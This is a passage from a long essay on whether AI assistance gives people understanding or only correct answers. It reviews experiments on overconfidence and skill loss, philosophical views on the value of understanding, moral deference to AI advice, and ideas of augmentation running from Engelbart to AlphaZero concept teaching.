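These effects are small, and all the averages are near the bottom of the scale. People who had no explanation mostly knew that they didn't understand, which counts in Zagzebski's favour. The secrecy condition is also relevant to opaque AI. If borrowed confidence depends on access to the explanation, people should gain less of it from a system that nobody can question, provided they realize this. A chatbot that replies instantly to every "why" may give them the impression that it can be questioned.

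### Confidence with an AI assistant

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logical problems from the American law school admission test. They scored three points more than a comparison population that had taken the test, but overestimated their scores by four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged themselves less accurately. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that the AI scored higher on its own than the people using it. Misjudging a score is not quite the same as misjudging one's understanding. Someone could know that she had followed none of the AI's reasoning and still expect a perfect score because she trusts the AI.

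A study by Chromik and colleagues, which *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarizes, came closer to testing understanding. After reading explanations of how an AI model made its decisions, people felt they understood the model but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. However, the study tested people's understanding of an AI model, not of a physical system like the dam the hydrologist needs to understand.

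Explanations written by language models may make people feel that they understand more than they do. In an experiment reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants saw diagrams of how a model reached its decisions, with or without an AI-written commentary. The commentary raised their ratings of their own understanding and of their trust in the model, but these ratings can't show whether they understood more. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reviews evidence that longer and more elaborate explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper suggests that people struggle to tell whether they have understood an explanation or only read a fluent one.

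Robin Welsch, who worked on the law school study, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that most participants sent the AI a single prompt and accepted its answer. He suggests that an AI system could ask users to explain their reasoning, much as Rozenblit and Keil did. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with three designed to make students think harder, one of which had students write explanations for their future selves. Some students said the designs worked as intended, but on one task, the version that taught by contrasting cases did not significantly improve students' graded understanding.

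### What people can do once the AI is gone

Researchers can also take the AI away and test what people have learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs. In an early pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so for the main study Shen and Tamkin recruited on another platform and watched screen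 recordings.

The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin give this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and if the assistant made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur in about one in a hundred such experiments. The programmers with the assistant were not significantly faster, though all of them finished, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The gap in scores was widest on the questions about bugs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI made more mistakes (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them on their own. Some of those mistakes can't be fixed without learning how Trio works.

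Most of the programmers with the assistant did ask it to explain things. Shen and Tamkin sorted them by how they had used it.

| Pattern | What the programmers did | Number | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
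| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly had the AI check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The groups are also tiny, so the results don't establish that anyone who asks for explanations will learn. The randomized comparison supports only the claim that giving people this assistant lowered their scores on average. It covered one library and one hour, and newer models have since overtaken the one it used.

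The programmers were partly aware of how much they had learned. Those who worked without AI rated their learning higher, and they had in fact learned more. Some who used AI said they had been lazy or still had many gaps in their understanding. This is another case of people noticing that their own understanding was incomplete, though they said so after a quiz that may have revealed the gaps.

Schoolchildren in Turkey were worse at judging their own learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of GPT-4 in mathematics lessons in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a randomized trial in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at one high school, over four ninety-minute sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutoring version that gave hints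 but not the answer, and some without AI. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later unaided test. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

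The tutoring version caused no measurable loss but also no gain, despite the large improvement during practice. So how well people do with an AI is a poor guide to how well they will do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds the same pattern across controlled experiments. AI often improves immediate performance and leaves later unaided performance flat or lower, though the results depend heavily on how the interaction is designed. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale, because the data companies collect on AI use don't record whether anyone is learning.

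One reason for the losses may be that the AI puts the information together for people. PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* describes experiments in which people learned about a topic from either an AI's synthesis or ordinary web links. Those who read the synthesis gained shallower knowledge, even when both groups received the same facts. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without help, then with simulated AI help available on request, then without help again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final round, though this again compares people who made different choices.

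Some people who use AI do not seem to be harmed by it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed a stronger signature of AI use generally improved more slowly. This was not true of users on the rosters of two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among those who joined in the AI era and reached the collegiate contest, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better performance where AI was forbidden. But only people who have acquired the skill reach that contest, so anyone whom AI had harmed would be missing from the group. The result shows that people can use AI heavily and still become very good, but it does not show that AI made these programmers better.

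### Messeri and Crockett's warning

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists may also think they understand more than they do. They describe four roles that scientists hope AI will fill. An Oracle would read the literature and suggest hypotheses, a Surrogate would generate data in place of human participants or expensive measurements, a Quant would analyse data too complex for people, and an Arbiter would judge papers and predict which findings will hold up. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists will be inclined to treat such systems as colleagues who understand, and will mistake that apparent understanding for their own, as Sloman and Rabb's participants did.

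Messeri and Crockett illustrate the illusion of explanatory depth with a scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy, and who therefore believes she understands the phenomenon better than she does. The hydrologist, whose system is also right 97% of the time, could easily make this mistake. They also describe two illusions that can affect a whole field. Scientists may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. They may also think that an AI system has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects those of its developers and training data. More accurate systems would not remove these illusions, and might make them worse because scientists would trust the systems more.

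This is a prediction about scientists, but most of the evidence for it comes from studies of other people, such as online volunteers and students who took tests with AI help. Scientists might be better at noticing what they don't understand, or worse, because they are used to relying on specialists. Messeri and Crockett call for research on whether expertise and stage of training make a difference.

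Two later papers continue the argument without testing it on scientists who use AI. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists have always believed they understand more than they do, and that models which predict well make this worse. In the 1690s, for example, Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most probable, but his explanation would have led to wrong answers in slightly different problems. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, questions whether scientists generally suffer from such illusions. He argues that every explanation is incomplete, and that scientists who treat theirs as provisional are not deceived about this. He recommends stating predictions publicly before collecting data and writing theories as formal models, since both can reveal when scientists understand less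 than they think.

If illusions of understanding were already common among scientists, the question is whether AI makes them more common. Answering it would require comparing scientists who work with AI to scientists who don't, on problems where somebody can check their explanations.

### What the tests measure

Philosophers who write about understanding why something is so mostly care whether a person can reason with the connection between cause and effect. The experiments also measured other things. Ward's participants estimated what they could recall, and those in the search experiments rated how well they could explain. The Turkish test measured whether students could solve problems on topics they had practised, which a student can sometimes do by following a memorized procedure. Chromik's participants tried to predict what a model would do in new cases, which is much closer to the abilities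 Hills describes, as is finding the fault in an unfamiliar piece of code. The results are therefore better evidence about skill and confidence than about understanding why, which only a few tasks tested.

A defender of extended understanding could also object to testing the programmers without the AI, since Barbara, the engineer who works out Dutch roll by sketching it, would do badly on a test without paper. The programmers might have done well on the quiz with the assistant. But someone who had never seen Trio would also do well by copying the questions into the assistant, so a quiz taken that way would not show what the programmers had learned.

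Almost all the AI systems in these experiments could explain their answers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o give worked solutions, and users can ask them why a step is right. The losses in Turkey and among the programmers therefore occurred even though explanations were available, which suggests that access to explanations is not enough to prevent them. But the experiments don't compare explanations with bare answers. The programmers who delegated everything came closest to receiving bare answers, and even they could have read the working code. Chess and Go players have trained with programs that recommend moves without giving reasons, so their experience is better evidence of whether explanations matter.

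A bare answer might create less of an illusion than a fluent explanation. The hydrologist who reads only "this section will fail" has no explanation about sand to mistake for her own insight, and Sloman and Rabb's participants, who had no explanation either, rated their understanding low. She also has much less to learn from. She could use the answer to check her own prediction if she had made one first, but she would need to know something about soils to make it.

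Researchers could test this by giving the four versions of the dam case to four groups of people who know as little about soils as she does. Participants would rate how well they understand why the section will fail, then predict what would happen if the reservoir were three metres lower or the sand were replaced with clay. On any of the philosophical accounts, the people who had followed the explanation should do best on the new questions. None of the accounts implies how people would rate their own understanding. If long explanations raise confidence whether or not they help, people who had leafed through several hundred pages of equations might well rate their understanding higher than people who had read the single word "seepage".

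## What understanding is worth beyond a correct answer

Experiments can measure how much people understand after using an AI system, but not whether that understanding matters. Suppose the hydrologist's system were always right and she knew it. She would warn the right towns every time, and her ignorance about sand would never lead to a drowning. Some philosophers think she would still lack something valuable for its own sake. Others, along with many engineers, value understanding for what people can do with it, such as planning the next step or holding officials to account.

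### Understanding as an achievement

Pritchard's idea that understanding is an achievement, which pessimists use to argue that nobody can pass it on by telling, is also his explanation of its value, since a success that comes from ability seems better than one that comes from luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon with the first symptoms of a degenerative brain disease. During a heart bypass he forgets which blood vessel to use, picks one, and happens to be right. The patient does just as well, but we value the operation differently once we learn that it succeeded by luck. Similarly, a stolen Olympic medal doesn't have the value of one that an athlete has won. Pritchard's argument runs roughly as follows:

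1. Achievements are valuable for their own sake, apart from their results.
2. Understanding is always an achievement, and one that takes significant skill or overcomes a significant obstacle.
3. Therefore understanding is always valuable for its own sake.

Knowledge doesn't always have this value, because people can often gain it by taking someone's word, which takes little ability. So the hydrologist who has only the answer may know that the section will fail but have achieved little.

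One objection to premise 1 is that some achievements are trivial or evil. A person can competently count the blades of grass on a lawn, or skilfully organize a genocide. Pritchard replies that he means only the value a success has as an achievement, which other considerations can outweigh. His reply is consistent, but it leaves open how much the hydrologist loses by not understanding the dam, since counting grass has the same kind of value.

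One objection to premise 2 is that some understanding is effortless. Hazlett's dog owner, for example, sees at once why the pillow is in tatters. Pritchard could call this a weak achievement, a success through ability that takes little skill or effort. But then understanding would not always be the stronger kind of achievement he says it is. Gwen Bradford denies that there are weak achievements, because she thinks every achievement takes great effort.

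Tying the value of understanding to difficulty also implies that an AI system could give people something more valuable by explaining things badly. Suppose one system explains the dam so clearly that the hydrologist immediately sees how it will fail, while another's muddled explanation takes her a week of hard work to follow. If she ends up understanding the dam equally well, it is hard to believe that the muddled explanation gave her something better. She might be prouder of the week's work, but that is a reason to value the work rather than the understanding.

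Kvanvig thinks instead that curiosity drives people's thinking, and that understanding has value because it is what typically satisfies curiosity. Grimm suspects that this is backwards, and that people want to make sense of things because it is good to do so. He adds that they want to actually make sense of things, not just feel that they have. Someone with an illusion of understanding has satisfied her curiosity but is still missing something, which supports Grimm. It is plausible, then, that the hydrologist would be better off understanding even a dam she will never see again, though nobody would delay a flood warning for that benefit.

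### Understanding to participate

In *Understanding is the new bottleneck* (2026), Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, argues that programmers who work with AI agents need to "understand to participate". A project involves many rounds of work with an agent, and a programmer's ideas for the next round depend on her understanding of what the agent has built so far. Programmers usually say that they need to understand an agent's code to check it, but Litt thinks this reason is getting weaker because agents are getting better at checking their own work.

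Litt connects this to cognitive debt, a term the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey helped to popularize. In a passage Willison quotes, she says the debt is in the developers' heads, since they may no longer know what the program is supposed to do or how to change it, even if an agent's code is easy to understand. Litt's remedy is to have an agent write an explanation of each change, with five quiz questions at the end. He won't send code to colleagues until he can pass the quiz, which also stops the agent from getting too far ahead of him.

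Litt's argument applies to the hydrologist even if her system never makes a mistake, because it can give her only the answers she thinks to ask for. Given only the answer, she would probably think to ask whether lowering the reservoir would save the section. She would be much less likely to ask about sinking a wall through the sand, because she doesn't know the sand is there.

But she could ask the system for the best repair, and it could recommend building the wall. A system that also supplies the ideas would leave her little to contribute except the wish to save the dam. Litt's argument is therefore strongest while people still have better ideas than the system about what to do next. After that, its strength depends on whether people want to take part anyway. Litt does, but an owner who only wants a safe dam might not.

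Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, replies to Litt that programmers have always made progress by finding things they can safely forget. For example, nobody inspects the machine instructions a compiler produces from their code. Haldar accepts that losing track of a program is dangerous. He cites a 1985 essay by Peter Naur, who thought that what matters most about a program is the theory of it in its programmers' minds. On this view, a program can still run and yet be dead because nobody knows why it works or how to develop it. But no programmer can keep in mind everything from her own code down to the physics of the processor, so Haldar recommends understanding whatever is relevant to the decision at hand.

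He thinks the present trouble comes from systems that are almost good enough. Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in a 1983 paper about factories and other industrial plants. Automation takes over the easy, regular work and leaves people to handle rare emergencies without the practice the regular work used to give them. If this is the whole problem, people will need to understand less as the systems improve, and they won't need to understand at all once a system is reliable enough.

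### Finding out whether a system is reliable enough

Someone would have to establish that a system is that reliable. If the hydrologist asks her system whether it can be trusted on old earth dams, an unreliable system may answer yes just as a reliable one would, so its answer is hardly evidence. Heidari and Mohseni argue that even a system that is more accurate than people may not stay accurate in new areas or pursue its users' ends. They say that confirming either requires a check that doesn't rest wholly on the systems being checked, and that people who understand the subject have to provide this check until another independent one exists.

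People can't be required to independently check every source they rely on. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, points out that such a rule would lead to a regress, because we would also have to check whatever told us that the source was reliable. A hydrologist doesn't prove that her eyes work before she reads a gauge, but she would soon find out if they were failing, because she would bump into things and other people would disagree with her. If AI systems could be evaluated only by other AI systems, a mistake they all shared might never be found.

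Some independent checks don't require understanding, since anyone can see whether a dam survived a flood. But it takes many such checks to establish high reliability. A system that is wrong in one case out of a hundred has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a mistake, so a perfect record over 300 floods would only just justify 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Equal confidence that it is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 floods, all at dams similar to the one being assessed. Few owners of old earth dams will have such records. An engineer who understands seepage can help when the records are insufficient, because she may notice that this dam differs from the others in a way that matters.

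This is a good reason for somebody to understand dams, but not for every user of the system to do so. Programmers can ignore what compilers do partly because other engineers understand compilers. Heidari and Mohseni also accept that the usefulness of understanding would matter less if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and shared human aims.

### Contesting decisions

Heidari and Mohseni think understanding would still matter, because a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest what they don't understand.

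Citizens already live with decisions they don't understand, but somebody else does understand them and can be made to answer questions. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates or how inspectors certify a dam, and Hardwig would advise most of them not to try to judge such matters for themselves. A democracy can manage with voters who know nothing about soil, as long as opponents of a plan can find an engineer who understands soil and is willing to criticize the plan.

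Suppose the system recommends emptying the reservoir, which would protect the towns but ruin the farmers who use the water. The farmers can object that this is unfair, or demand compensation, without knowing anything about soil. If the system correctly predicted the results of every option, the farmers and the townspeople could even vote on which option to choose. But unless someone on the farmers' side understood the dam, they would struggle to argue that a prediction was wrong, or that the options should have included a wall.

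Heidari and Mohseni compare choosing goals to holding an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, they say, its announcement could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. This is a convincing reason for people to choose their own goals, but a weaker reason for them to understand what they are choosing, since an election has this authority even when voters understand very little. Understanding matters to the choice because people who can't examine their options depend on whoever chose those options.

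The pair also say that people should adopt an AI's proposals only for reasons they can state, and should keep real authority to reject them. This allows more deference than it may seem to, because "the system is right 97% of the time" is a reason anyone can state.

### The cost of waiting

Insisting on understanding before acting can lead to deaths. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still treat bipolar disorder with lithium, which they don't fully understand either.

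Suppose that a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, that trials have found it safe, and that explaining how it works would take five years. If we waited for the explanation, 50,000 people the drug could have saved would die. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the drug has a danger only the explanation would reveal. If the danger would kill 200,000 people, the expected loss from going ahead is 20,000 lives, so it is better not to wait. If it would kill a million, the expected loss is 100,000 and it is better to wait. Waiting therefore makes more sense for something that nobody can undo, such as releasing an engineered organism into the wild, than for a drug that doctors can stop prescribing at the first sign of harm.

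Heidari and Mohseni would let people use verified findings at once. In emergencies, they would also let researchers leave the investigation and its interpretation entirely to AI, on four conditions. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must choose this democratically, the researchers must disclose it, and explaining the results must later take priority. However, a democratic decision may take more time than an emergency allows. Heidari and Mohseni also concede that explaining treatments that already work takes effort away from finding new ones.

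Doctors who use anaesthesia and lithium have more than a bare answer, though. Anaesthetists who didn't know how ether acts on the brain still learned how the dose affects breathing and the signs of danger, so they could adapt to an unusual patient. Doctors who prescribe lithium monitor its level in the blood, because slightly too much is poisonous. They can answer many questions about what would happen if they changed the treatment, which is a large part of understanding on Grimm's account. So although these treatments show that people can do without the deepest explanation of something, they don't show that people can safely do without any explanation.

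### Moral questions

Relying on an answer one doesn't understand seems worst when the question is about right and wrong. Howell imagines an app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps finds a restaurant. A person who can't decide whether to eat a steak asks the app and believes its answer. Many people who readily rely on Google Maps feel something is wrong with relying on Google Morals in this way, and Howell thinks the feeling persists even if the app's answers are correct.

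Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains what is missing by applying her six abilities to moral cases:

1. An action has moral worth only if it is right and the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. Someone who acts only on another person's word does not act for those reasons, because she doesn't grasp them.
3. Therefore her action may be right, but it has no moral worth.

Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well, but he is not responding to what makes the act right. Markovits objects that a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it is acting for a good reason. Hills answers that this objection overlooks the difference between the adviser, who sees why the act is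 right, and the person who follows the advice.

Hills thinks people whose moral judgement is poor may do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told than to work out moral questions alone. Similarly, someone who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't try to copy a temperate person who drinks a single glass.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that relying on other people's moral judgement is both common and sensible. In one example, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it is fair to ask his parents for more money than hers, since his are richer. They may know exactly how his parents would react and still be unsure whether it is fair, so when they ask a friend, they are asking for a moral judgement. They have good reason to ask, because they would like the request to be fair, and this may bias their own judgement. Sliwa adds that some people are better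 at certain moral distinctions, such as that between teasing and bullying, just as some doctors are better at reading X-rays. She thinks the cases that make deference look bad are bad for other reasons. For example, a man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he needs to ask.

A 2013 post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera argues that someone who doesn't know a moral truth has no understanding of it to lose, so hearing it from a reliable source can't make her understand it less. She should not be satisfied with being told, but that is no reason to refuse to listen. In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimize their risk of doing wrong, and that this sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert.

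Sliwa and Enoch seem right about what people should do. If the hydrologist is about to wrong someone and a reliable adviser could stop her, her potential victim gains nothing if she works it out alone. Hills can accept this, since she describes an ideal that not everyone can meet. Howell also thinks the fault is usually in the person, not in the act of deferring. Someone who believes only on an app's word that she should help the needy may feel no urge to help them. Hills replies that people who reach the same belief by intuition may not feel that urge either, and that the right feelings could come later.

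### Moral advice from an AI

Howell thinks that some kinds of moral deference are worse than others. It is usually fine to rely on someone for facts, such as whether an animal can suffer, and then draw one's own moral conclusion. It is somewhat troubling to have someone else apply one's values, as when a churchgoer asks a priest how to balance honesty against honouring her parents, and more troubling if she can't tell which of her values he applied. The worst kind is adopting a new value merely because someone else holds it. A person can do any of these things with an AI system, sometimes in a single conversation.

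Sliwa's defence of moral testimony extends to an AI only if it is a good judge of the question. This is harder to establish than whether it is right about dams, because no event like a flood will show whether the couple's request was fair. It seems that a person can check an adviser's moral record only if she can already recognize the right answers, in which case she hardly needs the adviser. Howell suggests that she could check its answers to the questions she judges well and then rely on it for others. But the others may differ in ways that matter, which is also the problem with accuracy tests for neural networks. An adviser must also be free of the biases of the person who asks. Anthropic's experiment with planted hints suggests that a model can be influenced by cues in the question, so a girl who describes her friends' bullying as teasing might get advice that reflects her own bias.

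In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) report three studies of everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI, but AI advice changed their judgements as much as human advice did. In another study, whether people had first seen a language model give good advice or inappropriate and irrelevant advice had no effect on how much it later persuaded them. In the last study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though patently absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) likewise found that a chatbot didn't need to give an argument to influence people.

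Some of the people who received good reasons may have understood them, since how much advice persuades someone doesn't measure how well she understands it. But the results make it harder to apply Sliwa's defence to chatbots. In her examples, people ask a friend because they have reason to think the friend has good judgement. When participants had evidence of how good the model's advice was, they didn't use it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which people repeatedly asked an AI to approve their spending, dating or career choices, and often adopted its moral language without working out their own view.

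If Hills is right, an AI that only delivers moral verdicts can at best get people to do the right thing. She would prefer one that helps people think a problem through, because she has no objection to advice that they assess for themselves. Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that people can gain moral understanding from testimony if it is cooperative and not merely deferential. If Sliwa is right, even a bare verdict may be worth following, but only on questions that the AI has proved good at judging. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that, on expert questions, people treat an AI's output as one reason among others and not as a replacement for their own judgement. Someone who treated moral advice the same way could take it seriously, as Sliwa recommends, and keep thinking about the question, as Hills recommends.

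The hydrologist's warning also involves a moral question. Evacuating a hospital below the dam may kill a few frail patients, while staying may drown everyone inside. If the system outputs only "evacuate", she can't tell how much of its answer rests on a forecast about the dam and how much on a judgement about which risk to take with other people's lives. She can rely on the forecast if the system has a good record on dams like hers, but that record isn't evidence that its moral judgement is sound. If a patient dies during the evacuation, the family will want her to explain why moving him was right.

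## Augmentation that supplies conclusions and augmentation that builds understanding

To tell the patient's family why moving him was right, the hydrologist would have to understand the danger he was in. Early plans to strengthen human thought with computers included this kind of understanding. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it well enough for her needs, and solve it. He counted faster and better comprehension as a gain, as well as faster and better solutions, so a machine that supplied only solutions would meet only part of his definition.

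Engelbart's example is an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer he calls a "clerk". The clerk draws the hillside, shows the structure from any angle, and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect need not follow that calculation, so in a sense he gets only a conclusion. But he knows why glare endangers drivers, and he can move the window and ask again, so he can explain the design even though he can't explain how the clerk reached its answer.

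Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, treated a person and her tools, language, methods and training as one system, but he described that system as "developing comprehension within the individual" as well as solving problems. The architect in his example was supposed to end up understanding more, however much of the work the computer "clerk" did.

### Oracles and tools to think with

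Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017) contrasts two ideas of what computers are for. In the first, people outsource problems to a machine, which in its most ambitious form is an oracle that answers better than any human. In the second, the machine changes the concepts and operations people think with, as algebra changed how people thought about geometry after Descartes. Carter and Nielsen call this second use cognitive transformation and consider it the more profound aim.

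One of Carter and Nielsen's examples is a tool for designing fonts. A 64-by-64-pixel picture of a letter has 4,096 pixels, but a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts can produce the letter from 40 numbers. To make a control for boldness, they average the 40 numbers for some bold fonts, do the same for some fonts that aren't bold, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding a little of the difference to any font's numbers makes it bolder. Users can make their own controls by choosing examples, such as five to ten fonts with serifs and five to ten without.

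The network learned from examples to make an A bolder by lowering the crossbar, which keeps the small triangle at the top open. Professional designers do the same to keep the letter legible. A crude program would thicken every line, which soon fills in the triangle. Someone who moves the control back and forth can see the crossbar drop and use the idea in her own drawings.

She may also notice nothing and just take the bold font. Carter and Nielsen concede that the principle is only implicit in their model, and would prefer a system that found such principles and displayed them. The controls can also mislead. In some face models, adding a smile makes a face look more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training pictures. The essay argues from prototypes and doesn't test what users learned, so it shows how an AI tool could teach people to think differently, but not how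 often that happens.

A comparable tool for the hydrologist would show a cross-section of the dam. She could raise the reservoir level and watch the flow through the sand speed up, then replace the sand with clay and watch it slow. If the display showed only "fail" or "hold", she would get quick answers but would again be consulting an oracle.

### Answers delivered to the brain

In his 2016 book *The Internet of Us*, the philosopher Michael Lynch imagines "neuromedia", a smartphone shrunk and wired into the brain so that a person can look something up just by thinking. He suggests that people who had relied on it for generations would feel as if they had gone blind if a disaster destroyed the network. Lynch accepts that neuromedia could give people a great deal of knowledge, but denies that it would be enough for understanding, which he regards as something like a creative act.

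Keith Lehrer's story of Mr Truetemp raises doubts about whether a conclusion supplied by a device even counts as knowledge. A surgeon secretly implants an accurate thermometer in Truetemp's head, along with a device that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and it is. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature, because Truetemp has no idea where the thought came from or that such thoughts are accurate. Lehrer uses the story to object to theories on which a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it.

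The verdict is less secure than it looks, because Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg found in 2008 that people's willingness to say that Truetemp knows depended on which other examples they had just considered. But whether or not he knows that it is 104 degrees, he doesn't understand why it is so hot, because his thought contains nothing about the sun, the wind or the season.

The hydrologist would likewise understand no more about the dam if an implant turned her system's answers into thoughts, and in one way she would be worse off than with her phone. When she reads an answer on her phone, she knows it came from the system and can ask whether the system's 97% record covers old earth dams. A thought from a secret implant would seem to be her own judgement, so she wouldn't know there was a record to check. Telling her about the implant would help only if she could distinguish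 the thoughts it produced from her own.

### Installing an ability

An implant might supply abilities as well as beliefs. In the film *The Matrix*, Neo's companions load kung fu into his brain. Hazlett uses this scene against Hills's claim that the abilities involved in understanding come from practice, since we can at least imagine someone acquiring an ability without practice. If the hydrologist had soil mechanics loaded into her brain this way, she would be as well off as if a stroke had left her with a dam engineer's skills, and it would be hard to deny that she understood.

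This is a strong reply to the view that no implant could give understanding, but the implant it describes supplies far more than conclusions. Suppose instead that the device only supplies answers, so that when she wonders what would happen if the reservoir were three metres lower, the thought "it would hold" comes to her. She might pass Grimm's test of saying what would be different, yet she couldn't tell which facts the answer depended on. If she learned that the surveyors had mistaken clay for sand, she wouldn't know which of her beliefs to give up. With the installed skill, she would see at once that the whole story about the channel was in doubt.

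An engineer could improve the answering device until it supplied every step of the reasoning, in a form she could check against everything else she knew. It would then be hard to deny that the device had given her the ability. Hills, Sliwa and Hazlett would describe what she had gained differently, but on all three views the surgeon has to add something about how water brings down a dam, which the bare answer doesn't contain.

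In a 2019 paper on the epistemology of cognitive enhancement, J. Adam Carter and Pritchard ask what makes the results of such an enhancement the person's own. They argue that enhancement should aim at cognitive achievement, in Pritchard's sense, and not merely at accumulating knowledge. By this standard, Truetemp's correct beliefs about the temperature are not achievements, because their accuracy comes from the surgeon's device. Neo deserves no credit for acquiring kung fu, but when he blocks a punch, the success comes from a skill he now has. We likewise credit people for what they do with their inborn talents, even though they didn't earn those talents.

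However, installing the skill might not be enough at first. Philosophers who tie knowledge to ability, such as Pritchard, usually require the ability to be integrated with the rest of a person's thinking. The day after the operation, the hydrologist might draw conclusions about soil with no more idea than Truetemp of whether to trust them. She would have to use the skill for a while and see whether its predictions were correct.

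All this is imaginary. Present brain implants mostly read signals, for example to let a paralysed person move a cursor, or deliver fairly simple stimulation, as cochlear implants do for deaf people. Nobody knows how to write an understanding of soil into a brain. The practical question is whether people can acquire a machine's skill by ordinary learning.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, and it plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in the program that human players lack and to teach them to grandmasters.

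AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that the program preferred with others that it judged worse. They looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger at each step of the preferred continuation, and that involved as few of the network's internal values as possible. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept, and applied two filters:

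- Another AI agent had to be able to learn the concept. After studying positions that illustrated it, the agent had to get better at playing such positions.
- The concept had to be new. It had to carry information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

In one position that illustrates a concept, Black's king is exposed, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece on the king's side with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This slow plan gives Black time to recover, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that such concepts are difficult to put into words without oversimplifying them.

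They therefore taught by example. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports results for four leading grandmasters, who attempted 36 to 48 puzzles each. The players tried puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%.

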